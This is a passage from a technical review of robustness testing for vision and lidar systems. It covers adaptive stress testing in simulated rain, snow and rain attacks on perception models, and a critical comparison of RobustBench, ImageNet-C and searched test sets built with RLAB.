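Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give two reasons for looking for the most likely failure. It shows engineers a weakness they can fix, and its probability is an upper limit on that of any other single failure. The total probability of failure can still be much higher. Koren and colleagues also warn that the method needs accurate models of everything in the scene and can converge on a failure that is only locally optimal. The formula as printed, with the term they recommend, rewards unlikely disturbances, so anyone who implements it should check the sign of the penalty.

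Lee and colleagues optimise the reward with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of disturbance sequences. At each branching point, the search either tries a new random disturbance or repeats the known one with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average total reward that followed that disturbance, N the number of visits to the branching point, n the number of times the search has tried the disturbance there, and c a constant. The second term favours disturbances with few tries. Beyond the edge of the tree, the run continues at random to its end, and the result updates the averages.

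The search controls the simulator only by setting the seed, the number that starts the simulator's random generator, and it returns to an earlier state by replaying the same seeds. It doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state, so it is easy to attach to existing software. But similar seeds don't produce similar rain, so the search can't learn that heavier drops do more damage. It can only return to opening sequences of seeds that led to good results.

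In 100 encounters between two aircraft, the tree search found more near-collisions the longer it ran, while random sampling found none in the same time. The method is still in use. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it for ship systems, with weather loads among the possible disturbances.

### Rain on a laser scanner

In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) used adaptive stress testing to find failures of a self-driving car's perception in rain. The car uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Rain can keep a pulse from returning or make the measured distance less accurate. A drop can also reflect the pulse back, which creates a false point in the air. A simulator called LISA adds these effects to recorded scans.

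The study used 123 clear-weather scenes of 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a collection of recorded real drives. The system under test had separate modules to detect vehicles, track them from scan to scan and predict their paths. It failed if the tracker lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres, or if the best of the five most confident predictions ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's true position. Errors that also occurred without rain didn't count.

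The tree search and the random search baseline each ran for up to 2,000 iterations per scene. Another baseline, ISO, uses the detector's internal features to find the laser points that matter most for recognising a vehicle, and deletes them.

| Search | Scenes with a failure | Points removed from the vehicle | Points changed in the whole scan | Observations before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | 69.1% | 8.1% | 0.11% | 5.8 |
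| Random, 20 to 40 mm of rain per hour | 25.1% | 0.047% | 3.9% | 12.2 |
| Tree search, 20 to 40 mm | 51.2% | 0.041% | 4.1% | 7.5 |
| Random, 5 to 15 mm | 22.1% | 0.031% | 3.5% | 13.9 |
| Tree search, 5 to 15 mm | 31.7% | 0.027% | 4.0% | 8.6 |

In the heavier rain, the tree search found failures in twice as many scenes as random search. It took 90 minutes per scene and random search took 60, but another 30 minutes would be unlikely to have doubled random search's result. The tree search's lead of about ten percentage points in the lighter rain is less certain because there were only 123 scenes. All of these failures were tracking failures. When only wrong predictions counted, the tree search succeeded in 29.3% of scenes, random search in 21.9% and ISO in none.

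The failures are rare even within the simulation. In at least a quarter of the scenes, the tree search found a failure in heavy rain although 2,000 random rain sequences had produced none. If that many random sequences produce no failure in a scene, probably fewer than 0.15% of all such sequences would cause one.

Delecki and colleagues conclude that their method finds likely failures with smaller disturbances than the baselines. Its disturbances are smaller than ISO's on the affected vehicle, but its rain changes about 40 times as many points across the whole scan. Its disturbances are about as large as those from random search. The percentages for the vehicle are also puzzlingly small. Even for a nearby car with 1,000 laser points, 0.04% is less than half a point, so either most of the failures come from displaced and false points or the column has the wrong unit.

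In the reward, "likely" refers to LISA's random draws, such as which points disappear at a given rain rate. Delecki and colleagues describe no penalty for the rain rate itself, so their agent, unlike the one in the example above, doesn't account for light rain being more common than a storm. By the usual American definition, heavy rain starts at 7.6 mm per hour, so even their milder setting is mostly heavy rain. Adding local rainfall statistics to the reward would make it reflect how common each rain rate is.

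### Moving snowflakes with gradients

Weather searches can use gradients instead of reinforcement learning. Schmalfuss and colleagues built a snow simulator that they could compute gradients through, and used the gradients to shift each flake slightly and change its colour and transparency. They attacked optical flow networks, which estimate how far each pixel moves between two video frames, on scenes from the animated film *Sintel*. The table gives the average change in the estimated motion, in pixels.

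| Network | 3,000 random flakes | 3,000 optimised flakes | 5,000 random flakes | Pixel perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 11.95 | 16.83 | 23.42 | 11.77 |
| RAFT | 5.03 | 10.32 | 9.81 | 12.96 |
| FlowFormer | 3.27 | 7.10 | 5.53 | 14.68 |

The optimised flakes hardly move from their starting positions, and people can't tell them from random snow. Optimising the flakes does about as much damage to RAFT as adding 2,000 more random ones, while for FlowNet2 the heavier random snow does much more damage than optimising. Researchers could therefore learn a good deal about how these networks cope with snow by simply adding more random flakes.

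The ranking of the networks also reverses between pixel perturbations and snow. FlowFormer, the most accurate of the three, changes its estimates most under pixel perturbations and least in snow. Schmalfuss and colleagues explain that accurate networks detect each flake as a small moving object, while the others spread its motion over the surroundings. Someone who used only the pixel perturbation results to choose a network for snowy roads would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

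### A rainy-day attack on vision-language models

*A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searches for rain that makes a CLIP model choose the wrong label. CLIP compares a photograph with a short text for each label and picks the best match. The first stage of the attack lays a fixed layer of rain over the photograph and tunes only its opacity. The second stage tunes six properties of the rain (brightness, density, length, width, direction and blur) together with several patches of light.

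The second stage uses CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, which needs no gradients:

1. It draws a group of candidate settings from a bell-shaped distribution over all the parameters.
2. It renders each candidate, queries the model and ranks the candidates, here by how far a wrong label leads the right one and how natural the picture looks.
3. It moves the centre of the distribution towards the best candidates and stretches it along the directions in which they lie.
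4. It repeats this with a new group.

If long streaks cause failures only in dense rain, for example, the distribution stretches towards streaks that are both longer and denser, so the next group contains more such combinations. Attacks improved as the group grew from 5 to 15 candidates, but larger groups helped little.

Hu and colleagues tested 300 photographs from 30 categories of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They mainly compared their method with ITA, an attack that changes only the lighting.

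| Model | Clean accuracy | ITA | Full rain attack | Without the lighting | Without multi-scale drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 46% | 35% | 61% | 85% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 64% | 42% | 53% | 81% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 84% | 58% | 67% | 85% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 51% | 54% | 66% | 73% |

They then gave the same altered pictures to six models that answer questions or write captions, including LLaVA and BLIP-2. Accuracy on questions fell by 27 to 33 points. Caption scores fell by 22 to 34 points, but these are harder to interpret because GPT-4o scored each caption on how confident it sounded, as well as on accuracy and consistency. A model that wrote "maybe a dog" lost points even if heavy rain in the picture made the doubt reasonable. All six are small models from before 2025, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

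The drops in accuracy are large, but the attack can change the image heavily. The opacity of the rain sheet can reach 0.7, which would leave only 30% of the original photograph, although a penalty discourages extreme values. The lighting formula halves the brightness wherever no patch of light falls, whereas ordinary rain dims a scene fairly evenly. For OpenCLIP, the lighting accounts for 26 of the 62 points lost.

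Hu and colleagues also don't report accuracy in random rain from the same simulator, so we can't tell how much of the loss is due to the search. In their first stage, with the fixed sheet and tuned opacity, at most 12.7% of attacks on Meta-CLIP succeeded, and the second stage raised this to 57.7%. The increase may partly reflect the search, but the second stage also adds new drops and lights, and random settings of those might do much of the damage without CMA-ES.

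### When the order of decisions matters

For each image, the rainy-day attack chooses all the parameters at once, renders the rain and checks the network's output, so reinforcement learning would have no sequence of choices to plan. Moss notes in *Adversarial Weakness Recognition for Efficient Black-Box Validation* that adaptive stress testing assumes a system that moves through a series of states, which limits its use on a set of separate images.

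A tracker is different because each scan changes its prediction for the next. In a demonstration with a single turning car, Delecki and colleagues' tree search removed 15 laser points at the third step and none before. The detected heading flipped by almost 180 degrees, and the system predicted that the car would drive the opposite way. ISO removed 112 points, spread over every step. The tree search caused a failure with fewer points removed because it could delay the removal until the tracker was vulnerable.

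Most weather parameters stay nearly constant during a driving scene. It therefore makes sense to choose visibility, rain rate and wind once per scene with a method such as CMA-ES, and to use reinforcement learning only for what changes from step to step, such as individual drops or the behaviour of other cars. *Dynasto* (2026) divides the work this way for driving tests in clear conditions. It uses reinforcement learning for the step-by-step part and searches the starting positions, lanes and speeds with a genetic algorithm, which like CMA-ES improves a population of candidates.

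A tester can try every option when there are only a few. In *RoboFail*, Sagar and Senanayake (2024) trained an agent to choose among about 20 changes to a robot's surroundings, such as a red table. Testing each change 100 times would take only about 2,000 runs and measure every failure rate with a standard error of at most five percentage points, though they argue that the agent tests risky changes more often than a simple loop would. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) also uses a short list of weather presets, including fog, rain, night and dusk. A language model picks one as part of a larger traffic scenario. The program runs each scenario first without the preset and then with it, so a tester can see whether the car would have crashed in clear weather too.

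Research on world models, which predict how a scene will develop after an action, supports choosing a search method to suit the problem. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Where World Models Break* that a specialised search did best when many different inputs interacted. Bayesian optimisation was slightly ahead with a single factor, and random search was among the strongest methods on some Atari tasks.

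### Simulated rain and real rain

Shi and colleagues call an input valid if the environment accepts it through its ordinary controls. They add, "Validity does not imply prevalence." Rain of 40 mm per hour is a valid input to LISA whether it falls weekly or once a decade. They also rerun each failure with new random seeds and slightly changed inputs, because a search that keeps the worst of many noisy results will often keep a fluke. For rain, this would mean redrawing the drops at the same density and trying slightly lighter and heavier rain.

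Such reruns still use the simulator, so they can't show whether it is wrong. Simulator errors matter more for a search than for a fixed benchmark. If a simulator draws one kind of streak badly, a benchmark will contain a few bad streaks, but a search may produce almost nothing else because those streaks are so effective at making the model fail. Hu and colleagues try to keep their pictures natural by penalising differences from the clean photograph. This limits the damage to the picture but doesn't make the rain realistic, since a photograph taken in a real downpour also differs a lot from a clear one.

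Even when a test uses real water, its rain can differ from natural rain of the same nominal intensity, which changes the sensor readings. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) examines this problem in test facilities that spray water from nozzles and usually state the intensity by the equipment settings. It proposes comparing the rain along the sensor's line of sight with a library of real rainfall and stating the equivalent natural intensity with an uncertainty range. A failure found by searching in LISA at "20 mm per hour" would need a similar conversion before a road operator could look up how often it might occur.

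The best evidence from real footage concerns fixed distortions. Agnihotri and colleagues found that the correlation between simulated distortions and ACDC was high for snow and low for fog. They also found that a worst-case score across the simulated distortions predicted performance in real bad weather better than the average did. This is mildly encouraging for searches, which also look for bad cases, but these distortions were a fixed set that nobody had tuned against the models. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same strong correlation for snow, but it uses the same two datasets and nearly the same words, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

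The result for fog may be due to ImageNet-C's simulated fog, which ignores distance and so can't follow the Koschmieder formula. A search with a depth-aware simulator might do better. Testing this requires images of real fog, and the collections are small. Foggy Driving, for example, has 101 images, so an accuracy near 50% on it has a standard error of about five percentage points.

Neither Delecki and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues compare the failures they found with failures in real rain. For the lidar search, a first check would be fairly easy, because nuScenes includes drives in the rain. If the system makes the same mistakes in those drives as in simulated rain, the failures found by the search are worth an engineer's time. One such mistake is predicting that a car pulling away beside it at a traffic light will turn into its lane.

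## How searched test sets compare with ImageNet-C and RobustBench

Each search described so far tests one system, but choosing between classifiers requires comparable scores. The public leaderboard RobustBench produces them by attacking every network separately under the same limits. Sarkar and colleagues instead search for distortions that fool one network, save the altered pictures, and test other networks on them. The saved pictures form a searched test set, which anyone can use like ImageNet-C, without running a search.

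### What RobustBench ranks

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) created *RobustBench* as a standard test because it was often unclear which published defences worked. Its leaderboard has two kinds of tables. One ranks networks by accuracy on the corruption benchmarks CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. The other ranks them by accuracy under bounded attacks, which may change a picture in any way within a set limit. In the main CIFAR-10 table, an attack may change each pixel value by at most 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. For ImageNet the limit is 4 steps.

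The standard attack, AutoAttack, combines four methods that need no tuning. Three follow the network's gradients, and the fourth is Square Attack, the black-box method that RLAB competes with. A picture counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly after all four attacks, and the share of such pictures is the robust accuracy. An example that Croce and colleagues publish with their software uses only two of the four attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures:

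| Stage | Pictures still classified correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46 | 92% |
| After the first attack fools the network on 19 | 27 | 54% |
| After the second attack fools it on one more | 26 | 52% |

The same network's robust accuracy is 59.5% on the full test set with all four attacks. Fifty pictures are far too few to measure robust accuracy accurately.

Robust accuracy measured with any attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, and ranks networks by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. One network from 2021 has a robust accuracy of 71.3% under AutoAttack but only 64.2% under a stronger test. RobustBench also generally excludes defences that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop, because these often block gradient-based attacks without making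 the network much more robust.

RobustBench's limits exclude most natural distortions. Darkening a whole photograph by a tenth changes white pixels by 26 steps out of 255, while the ImageNet limit is 4. Even RLAB's smallest searched noise, with an average L2 distance of 2.48, exceeds that limit because its L-infinity distance of 0.07 is about 18 steps. AutoAttack can reach a larger L2 distance, up to 4/255 × 388 = 6.1, but only by spreading small changes across the picture.

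A good rank under bounded attacks therefore doesn't imply a good rank on weather or blur. Three of the networks appear in both CIFAR-10 tables as follows:

| Network | Undistorted pictures | Bounded attacks | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.8% | 0.0% | 73.5% |
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarial training | 85.3% | 57.1% | 76.4% |
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarial training with extra data | 92.2% | 66.6% | 82.8% |

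Adversarial training improves average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, though much less than it improves accuracy under attack, and it lowers accuracy on some distortions. On 1,000 pictures with the strongest fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for the ordinary network and 22.0 to 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones.

### A leaderboard of older networks

In April 2026, the best network in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and the newest entries dated from 2024. The best figure for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, was 42.66%. The newest entry in the CIFAR-10-C table was from 2022 as of August 2025, and the two best networks were tied at 92.78%, about four percentage points below their accuracy on undistorted pictures. RobustBench is therefore a good record of defences up to 2024 but has little information about the models of 2026.

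*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports how much ordinary accuracy is lost by the 186 adversarially trained networks in its four tables for bounded attacks. The 30 ImageNet networks average 73.1% on undistorted photographs, 8.5 points lower than the same architectures without adversarial training. In the main CIFAR-10 table, the average loss is 7.6 points, although many of those comparisons use a similar architecture instead of the same one. A ranking by robust accuracy alone does not show this loss, which matters to anyone whose camera mostly takes clear pictures.

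Bunzel names a network called MeanSparse as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28%, its score under AutoAttack. A stronger attack lowered the score to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) makes a different objection. It found that changes of 8/255 are so large that even simple detectors catch nearly all the altered pictures, so a real attack would rarely succeed. This is a fair point about security, but it doesn't apply to natural distortions, because a car that detects fog still has to recognise the vehicle ahead.

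### From one failure to five severities

Sarkar and colleagues build their searched test set in three steps:

1. The search distorts patches of a picture until the victim model gets it wrong. This version is severity 1. Pictures that the victim model misclassifies from the start are left out.
2. Multiplying the distortion by 2, 3, 4 and 5 produces the other severities.
3. Other networks classify the searched pictures, the undistorted originals and the ImageNet-C versions of the same pictures. Their accuracies are averages over the five severities.

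At severity 5, the searched noise has a mean L2 distance of 58.8, compared with 99.3 for ImageNet-C. For blur, the distances are 25.6 and 79.8. Sarkar and colleagues write that they matched the two sets by keeping versions whose average L2 was within 25% of the benchmark's, but these distances are 41% and 68% lower. They acknowledge that theirs are often far lower. The searched distortions are also set at a fixed multiple of the level at which the victim model first fails, which leaves little room to match them to the benchmark.

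The searched test set probably starts from noise about seven times as large as the average L2 of 2.48 in the RLAB paper's introduction. That average comes from patches of 2 by 2 pixels, but Sarkar and colleagues used 8 by 8 patches for the ImageNet test set. In their later experiment on patch sizes, 8 by 8 patches had a mean L2 of 17.52. Five times that is 87.6, whereas five times 2.48 is only 12.4, far below the reported noise figure. The distance is also reduced by clipping, because pixel values can't go below black or above white. ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.38, would have an L2 of about 147 without clipping, but the measured distance is 99.3, about 67% of that. The same percentage of 87.6 is 59, almost exactly the reported figure.

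Severity also means something different in the two sets. In ImageNet-C, every photograph at severity 1 gets noise of the same strength. In the searched set, severity depends on how much distortion it took to fool the victim model, ResNet-50, on each photograph, and severity 5 is five times that amount. A beagle photograph that ResNet-50 barely recognises might get an L2 of 5 at severity 1, and a clear one an L2 of 30. Repeating the procedure with a victim model twice as hard to fool would put about twice as much distortion in all five severities, so scores on the old and new sets would not be comparable.

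### Accuracy on ImageNet

The table gives the accuracy of 12 networks when ResNet-50 is the victim model. The ImageNet-C columns cover only the pictures that are also in the searched set, so the scores differ from published ImageNet-C scores. The blur results in these columns are for defocus blur. NoisyMix, like AugMix and DeepAugment, trains a network on altered pictures. The DeiT networks are vision transformers.

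| Network | Searched noise | ImageNet-C noise | Searched blur | ImageNet-C blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | 81.7% | 89.0% | 59.7% | 57.4% |
| DeiT-S | 75.5% | 85.6% | 51.9% | 56.1% |
| NoisyMix, newer version | 41.8% | 65.7% | 40.2% | 49.8% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 37.0% | 67.9% | 28.9% | 54.9% |
| NoisyMix | 36.0% | 64.8% | 43.1% | 48.3% |
| AugMix | 32.8% | 50.8% | 36.5% | 51.6% |
| Wide ResNet-50, adversarial training | 25.9% | 31.2% | 38.0% | 23.5% |
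| ResNet-50, photographs and repainted pictures | 23.2% | 50.4% | 25.8% | 41.9% |
| The same, then photographs again | 22.8% | 39.3% | 27.0% | 40.9% |
| AlexNet | 19.3% | 12.5% | 22.3% | 12.8% |
| ResNet-50, repainted pictures only | 16.6% | 44.7% | 21.5% | 25.1% |
| ResNet-50 (victim model) | 0.0% | 36.6% | 0.0% | 37.9% |

The victim model, ResNet-50, scores 0% because the search continued until ResNet-50 misclassified each picture. Its 100% accuracy on the originals also results from how the test set was built. Any victim model that the search can fool would get the same two scores, so they aren't findings about ResNet-50.

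For most other networks, the searched pictures are harder than ImageNet-C even though their L2 distance is smaller. AugMix loses another 18 points on noise and 15 on blur. In the published conference version, Sarkar and colleagues say their pictures caused greater damage "across all robustness models", for both noise and blur. Their own results contradict this. On blur, DeiT-B is 2.3 points more accurate on the searched set, and the adversarially trained Wide ResNet-50 is 14.5 points more accurate. AlexNet, which has no special protection, is also more accurate on the searched pictures for both distortions. In their chart captions, they correctly write "in most cases".

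### Do the rankings change?

A harder test isn't necessarily more informative. If it lowers every network's accuracy but leaves their order unchanged, it won't change which one a buyer should choose. Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two tests agree on the order. With d for the difference between a network's two ranks and n for the number of networks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

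It is 1 if the two orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The victim model has to be left out because it is guaranteed to come last, which leaves 11 networks.

For noise, the two DeiT networks come first and second on both tests, and only six networks change places. The adversarially trained Wide ResNet-50 is seventh on the searched set and tenth on ImageNet-C, and the network trained only on repainted pictures is eleventh and eighth. Each contributes 3² = 9 to the sum. Four others move by one place, so the sum is 22 and

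ρ = 1 − 6 × 22 / (11 × 120) = 0.90

For blur, the squared rank differences add up to 64, and ρ is 0.71. The Wide ResNet-50 again changes rank the most, from tenth on ImageNet-C to fifth on the searched set. DeepAugment with AugMix drops from third to seventh. The Wide ResNet-50 accounts for much of the disagreement between the test sets. Without it, the correlations would be 0.95 for noise and 0.85 for blur.

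DeiT-B ranks first among the listed ImageNet networks on both tests, so the searched set mainly adds information about the lower-ranked ones. Neither correlation is precise, because the list has only 11 networks and seven of them are versions of ResNet-50.

### Relatives of the victim model

The seven versions of ResNet-50 lose the most accuracy on searched noise. They score 17 to 31 points lower than on ImageNet-C, while the two DeiT networks and the Wide ResNet-50 score only 5 to 10 points lower. AlexNet scores seven points higher, but its accuracy on ImageNet-C was only 12.5%, so it could not have fallen far. The DeiT networks were trained with noise, which might explain their small losses. Noise training explains less of the difference on blur, where most of the ResNet-50 versions lose 5 to 26 points, DeiT-S loses four, and the other DeiT network, the Wide ResNet-50 and AlexNet gain.

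We would expect this if the search had found weaknesses that ResNet-50 shares with its relatives. ImageNet-A has the same kind of bias because it consists of photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. In a searched set, the bias affects the distortion as well as the choice of photographs. The search adds noise to the patches that matter to ResNet-50, and a transformer may rely on other parts of the photograph.

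Part of the gap between DeiT-B and AugMix may therefore come from the choice of victim model. Sarkar and colleagues used only ResNet-50 as the victim in their ImageNet comparison. They could test for this effect by making a second ImageNet set with DeiT-B as the victim. If AugMix then did better than DeiT-S, for example, the ranking would reflect the victim model more than general robustness.

### Three victim models on CIFAR-10

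On CIFAR-10, Sarkar and colleagues did repeat the search with three victim models. Five of the ten robust networks in their main comparison, and an ordinary network, had these accuracies under noise:

| Network | CIFAR-10-C | Inception-V3 as victim | ResNet-50 as victim | VGG-16 as victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 90.9% | 80.6% | 83.7% | 70.9% |
| LRR CARD-Deck | 94.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 60.4% |
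| EDM | 87.7% | 64.3% | 71.2% | 57.9% |
| Binary CARD-Deck | 94.1% | 67.8% | 66.1% | 54.4% |
| AugMix (WideResNet) | 82.3% | 54.7% | 58.6% | 43.2% |
| Ordinary WideResNet | 46.6% | 33.4% | 36.5% | 29.8% |

The CIFAR-10-C column uses the images from the ResNet-50 set. PRIME trains a network on random combinations of simple transformations, the CARD-Decks are ensembles of compressed networks, and EDM is an adversarially trained network that learned partly from generated images.

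The choice of victim model changes how hard the set is but has little effect on how the networks rank. For the ten robust networks, the rank correlation between any two of the noise sets is between 0.87 and 0.99. Their correlation with CIFAR-10-C is lower, at 0.64 to 0.84. PRIME comes first on all three searched sets but only third or fourth on CIFAR-10-C. This is the paper's best evidence that a searched set can measure something that a corruption benchmark doesn't, because three separate searches gave the same result. It also suggests that the bias towards a victim model is smaller when none of the tested networks is closely related to it.

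The paper's appendix says that noise found with VGG-16 "did not transfer" to the robust networks. This contradicts the appendix's own results, since VGG-16 gives the lowest accuracies in the table above. The main text also says that noise did at least as much damage as CIFAR-10-C for every victim model. The appendix's sentence may be left over from an earlier version of the experiment, but readers can't tell which account is correct without the original files.

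### How much of the transfer is due to the search?

Sarkar and colleagues also tested the three victim models on one another's pictures. The figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over noise and blur:

| Victim model | ResNet-50 | Inception-V3 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0% | 12.2% | 8.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 20.2% | 0% | 12.2% |
| VGG-16 | 16.9% | 16.7% | 0% |

Pictures that fool one of these networks also reduce the others' accuracy to near the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Pictures made to fool ResNet-50 lower the other networks' accuracy the most, and VGG-16 loses the most accuracy on pictures made to fool other networks.

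Noise strong enough at severity 5 would fool all three networks wherever it was placed, so their shared failures don't show that the search found weaknesses common to them. The ordinary WideResNet, for example, correctly classifies 97.1% of the originals in the ResNet-50 noise set, 46.6% of their CIFAR-10-C versions and 36.5% of the searched versions. Unsearched noise therefore lowers its accuracy by about 50 points, and searched noise lowers it by about ten more. Even those ten points may not come from the search, because the two kinds of noise also differ in strength and coverage.

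A simple control would show whether the search finds weaknesses that other networks share. For each searched picture, the control would add the same noise to the same number of patches in the original image, chosen at random. If other networks did much worse on the searched pictures than on these, the chosen patches would matter to networks in general. Equally bad results on both would mean the search had found nothing that transfers. The experiment needs no new search and little computing time, but Sarkar and colleagues don't report one.

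The published transfer table averages over all five severities, and separate results for each would help too. A second network's error is good evidence of a shared weakness at severity 1, where the picture has only just fooled its victim model, but much weaker evidence at severity 5. A chart of ResNet-50's pictures shows the other two networks getting worse as the noise increases, which could reflect a shared weakness or just the heavier noise.

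### Problems with the blur sets

The blur results are less reliable than those for noise because the two tests use different kinds of blur. The search applies Gaussian blur, which averages nearby pixels with weights that fall off smoothly. The ImageNet-C comparison uses defocus blur, which spreads each point over a disc, as a badly focused lens does. Sarkar and colleagues chose defocus blur as the closest match among ImageNet-C's 15 distortions. A direct comparison was possible, however, because Gaussian blur is one of the four extra distortions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply for tuning.

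The choice of pictures also seems flawed. Each set contains only pictures that its victim model classifies correctly, which should be easier than average for other networks. This holds for the noise sets, where the ordinary WideResNet gets about 97% on the originals of all three, compared with 94.8% on the whole CIFAR-10 test set. But it gets only 81 to 91% on the originals of the blur sets. AlexNet shows the same pattern on ImageNet, with 56.5% overall, 67.6% on the noise set's originals and 51.5% on the blur set's.

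One possible explanation is that the blur search failed on the easier pictures and the test set left them out, which would produce a collection of fragile pictures. Another is that the originals were matched to the wrong distorted versions. It is particularly odd that the ResNeXt version of AugMix correctly classifies 82.6% of the originals in the Inception-V3 blur set but 84.6% of their blurred CIFAR-10-C copies.

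Sarkar and colleagues compare all versions of the same pictures, so neither test has easier photographs than the other. This doesn't make the photographs representative. A searched set contains only pictures that a particular victim model classified correctly before they were distorted and incorrectly afterward, so a network's accuracy on it differs from its accuracy in ordinary use.

Network rankings on the blur sets also differ most from those on the corruption benchmark. For the ten robust CIFAR-10 networks, the rank correlation with CIFAR-10-C is 0.07 with ResNet-50 as the victim model and −0.25 with Inception-V3. EDM comes first on both searched sets but eighth and ninth on the matching CIFAR-10-C pictures. Given the doubts about the originals, these correlations are weak evidence that different networks do better on Gaussian than on defocus blur, or on searched than on unsearched blur.

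Still, EDM and the Wide ResNet-50 that climbed from tenth to fifth on ImageNet both had adversarial training. Resistance to targeted changes may help a model more on a searched set than on a corruption benchmark, in which case a searched set would measure something between natural robustness and robustness to bounded attacks. Testing this would require blur sets with the same kind of blur and properly matched pictures.

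### Less distance, but not weaker noise

Sarkar and colleagues present the smaller L2 distance as an advantage because their images do more damage with less distortion. But L2 also falls when the same noise covers less of the image. If noise covers a share q of the pixels, its L2 is √q times that of the same noise over the whole image. Confining ImageNet-C's strongest noise to 35% of an image would lower its L2 from 99.3 to 99.3 × √0.35 = 58.7, almost the same as the searched set's 58.8.

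At severity 5, a searched beagle photograph probably has about as much noise on the affected patches as ImageNet-C's worst pictures, and none elsewhere. One dose of the search's noise has a standard deviation of 0.07, and five times that is 0.35, nearly as strong as ImageNet-C's 0.38. Patches with several doses would be noisier still.

Sarkar and colleagues say that their pictures "retain much more clarity", and their examples support this, partly because the backgrounds have no noise. But the noise is on the patches that ResNet-50 used, such as the dog's muzzle and ears, and a person trying to name the dog may care more about those. People's accuracy on the two sets would be a better measure of visible damage, and the LAION-C study shows how to collect it.

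L2 distance is an even worse measure of blur. Blurring a patch of clear sky changes almost no pixel values, while the same blur changes many in a patch of grass. The distance depends on which patches the search picks and how much it blurs them. A ratio of 79.8 to 25.6 therefore doesn't mean that ImageNet-C's images are three times as blurred.

### Choosing between the tests

Testing another network on a searched set takes one forward pass per picture, while a new RLAB search may need about two million if it measures every small patch at every step. But the set contains distortions that made the victim model fail, and these may not make the new network fail. The new network could score 80% on the set and still fail on every photograph when the search is run against it directly.

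Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C to measure performance on common distortions, not worst-case ones. It suits a buyer comparing networks for ordinary use, once someone has checked the simulated distortions against real ones. RobustBench's bounded attacks are suited to comparing defences against small, deliberate changes. For an auditor who wants to know where a single classifier fails, a new search is the most direct test. A searched set is most useful for showing whether a failure is specific to one network or common to many, provided it includes the same distortions at random positions.

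| Kind of test | What stays the same for every network | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption benchmark, such as ImageNet-C | The distorted pictures | Average accuracy under the listed distortions | Unlucky placements, and how often each distortion occurs |
| Bounded attacks, as in RobustBench | The original pictures, the attack and the limit on changes | An upper limit on accuracy in the worst case | Fog, blur and other changes beyond the limit |
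| Searched test set | The distorted pictures, chosen to fool one victim model | How far that model's failures carry over to others | The other networks' own worst cases |
| New search against each network, as with RLAB | The original pictures, the distortion filter and the step limit | An upper limit on the smallest distortion that causes a failure | Smaller failures that the search overlooks, and how likely any of them are |

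## Retraining on the failures that were found

Once a search has found pictures that a network gets wrong, the obvious repair is to train the network on them. This usually improves its accuracy on other pictures of the same kind. An engineer also needs to know whether retraining on noise from the search helps with blur and fog, which the network will encounter too, and whether a new search would find failures that the first one missed.

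### Five more epochs on searched pictures

Sarkar and colleagues used RLAB, their search for small distortions, on training pictures. They then trained the victim model on the results for five more epochs (passes through the data) at a reduced learning rate. They tested three networks on CIFAR-10-C and compared RLAB with three methods that alter training pictures without a search. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one picture into another, and AugMix combines several simple alterations of the same picture. The score is the degradation error:

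degradation error = average error on CIFAR-10-C − error on clean pictures

| Training method | Inception-V3 | DenseNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAB | 9.5% | 11% | 6% |
| AugMix | 11.5% | 15% | 13% |
| CutMix | 23% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| Mixup | 29% | 24% | 29% |

RLAB has the lowest degradation on all three networks, but degradation can also fall because a network gets worse on clean pictures. Suppose a network has an error of 5% on clean pictures and 15% on distorted ones. If retraining raises the clean error to 12% and changes nothing else, the degradation falls from 10 points to 3. Sarkar and colleagues don't list the clean errors beside these results, so readers can't check whether this happened.

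The AugMix results also look weak. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reported a total error of 12.7% on CIFAR-10-C for a DenseNet, so that network's degradation must have been below 12.7 points, not 15. The two DenseNets may differ in size, and the original trained for 200 epochs. If the DenseNet retrained with RLAB has a clean error of around 5%, which is typical for CIFAR-10, its total error is about 16%, worse than the original AugMix result.

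### Training on the test distortions

AugMix takes a picture x and makes three altered versions, each with a chain of one to three random operations such as rotating or shifting. It then blends them with the original:

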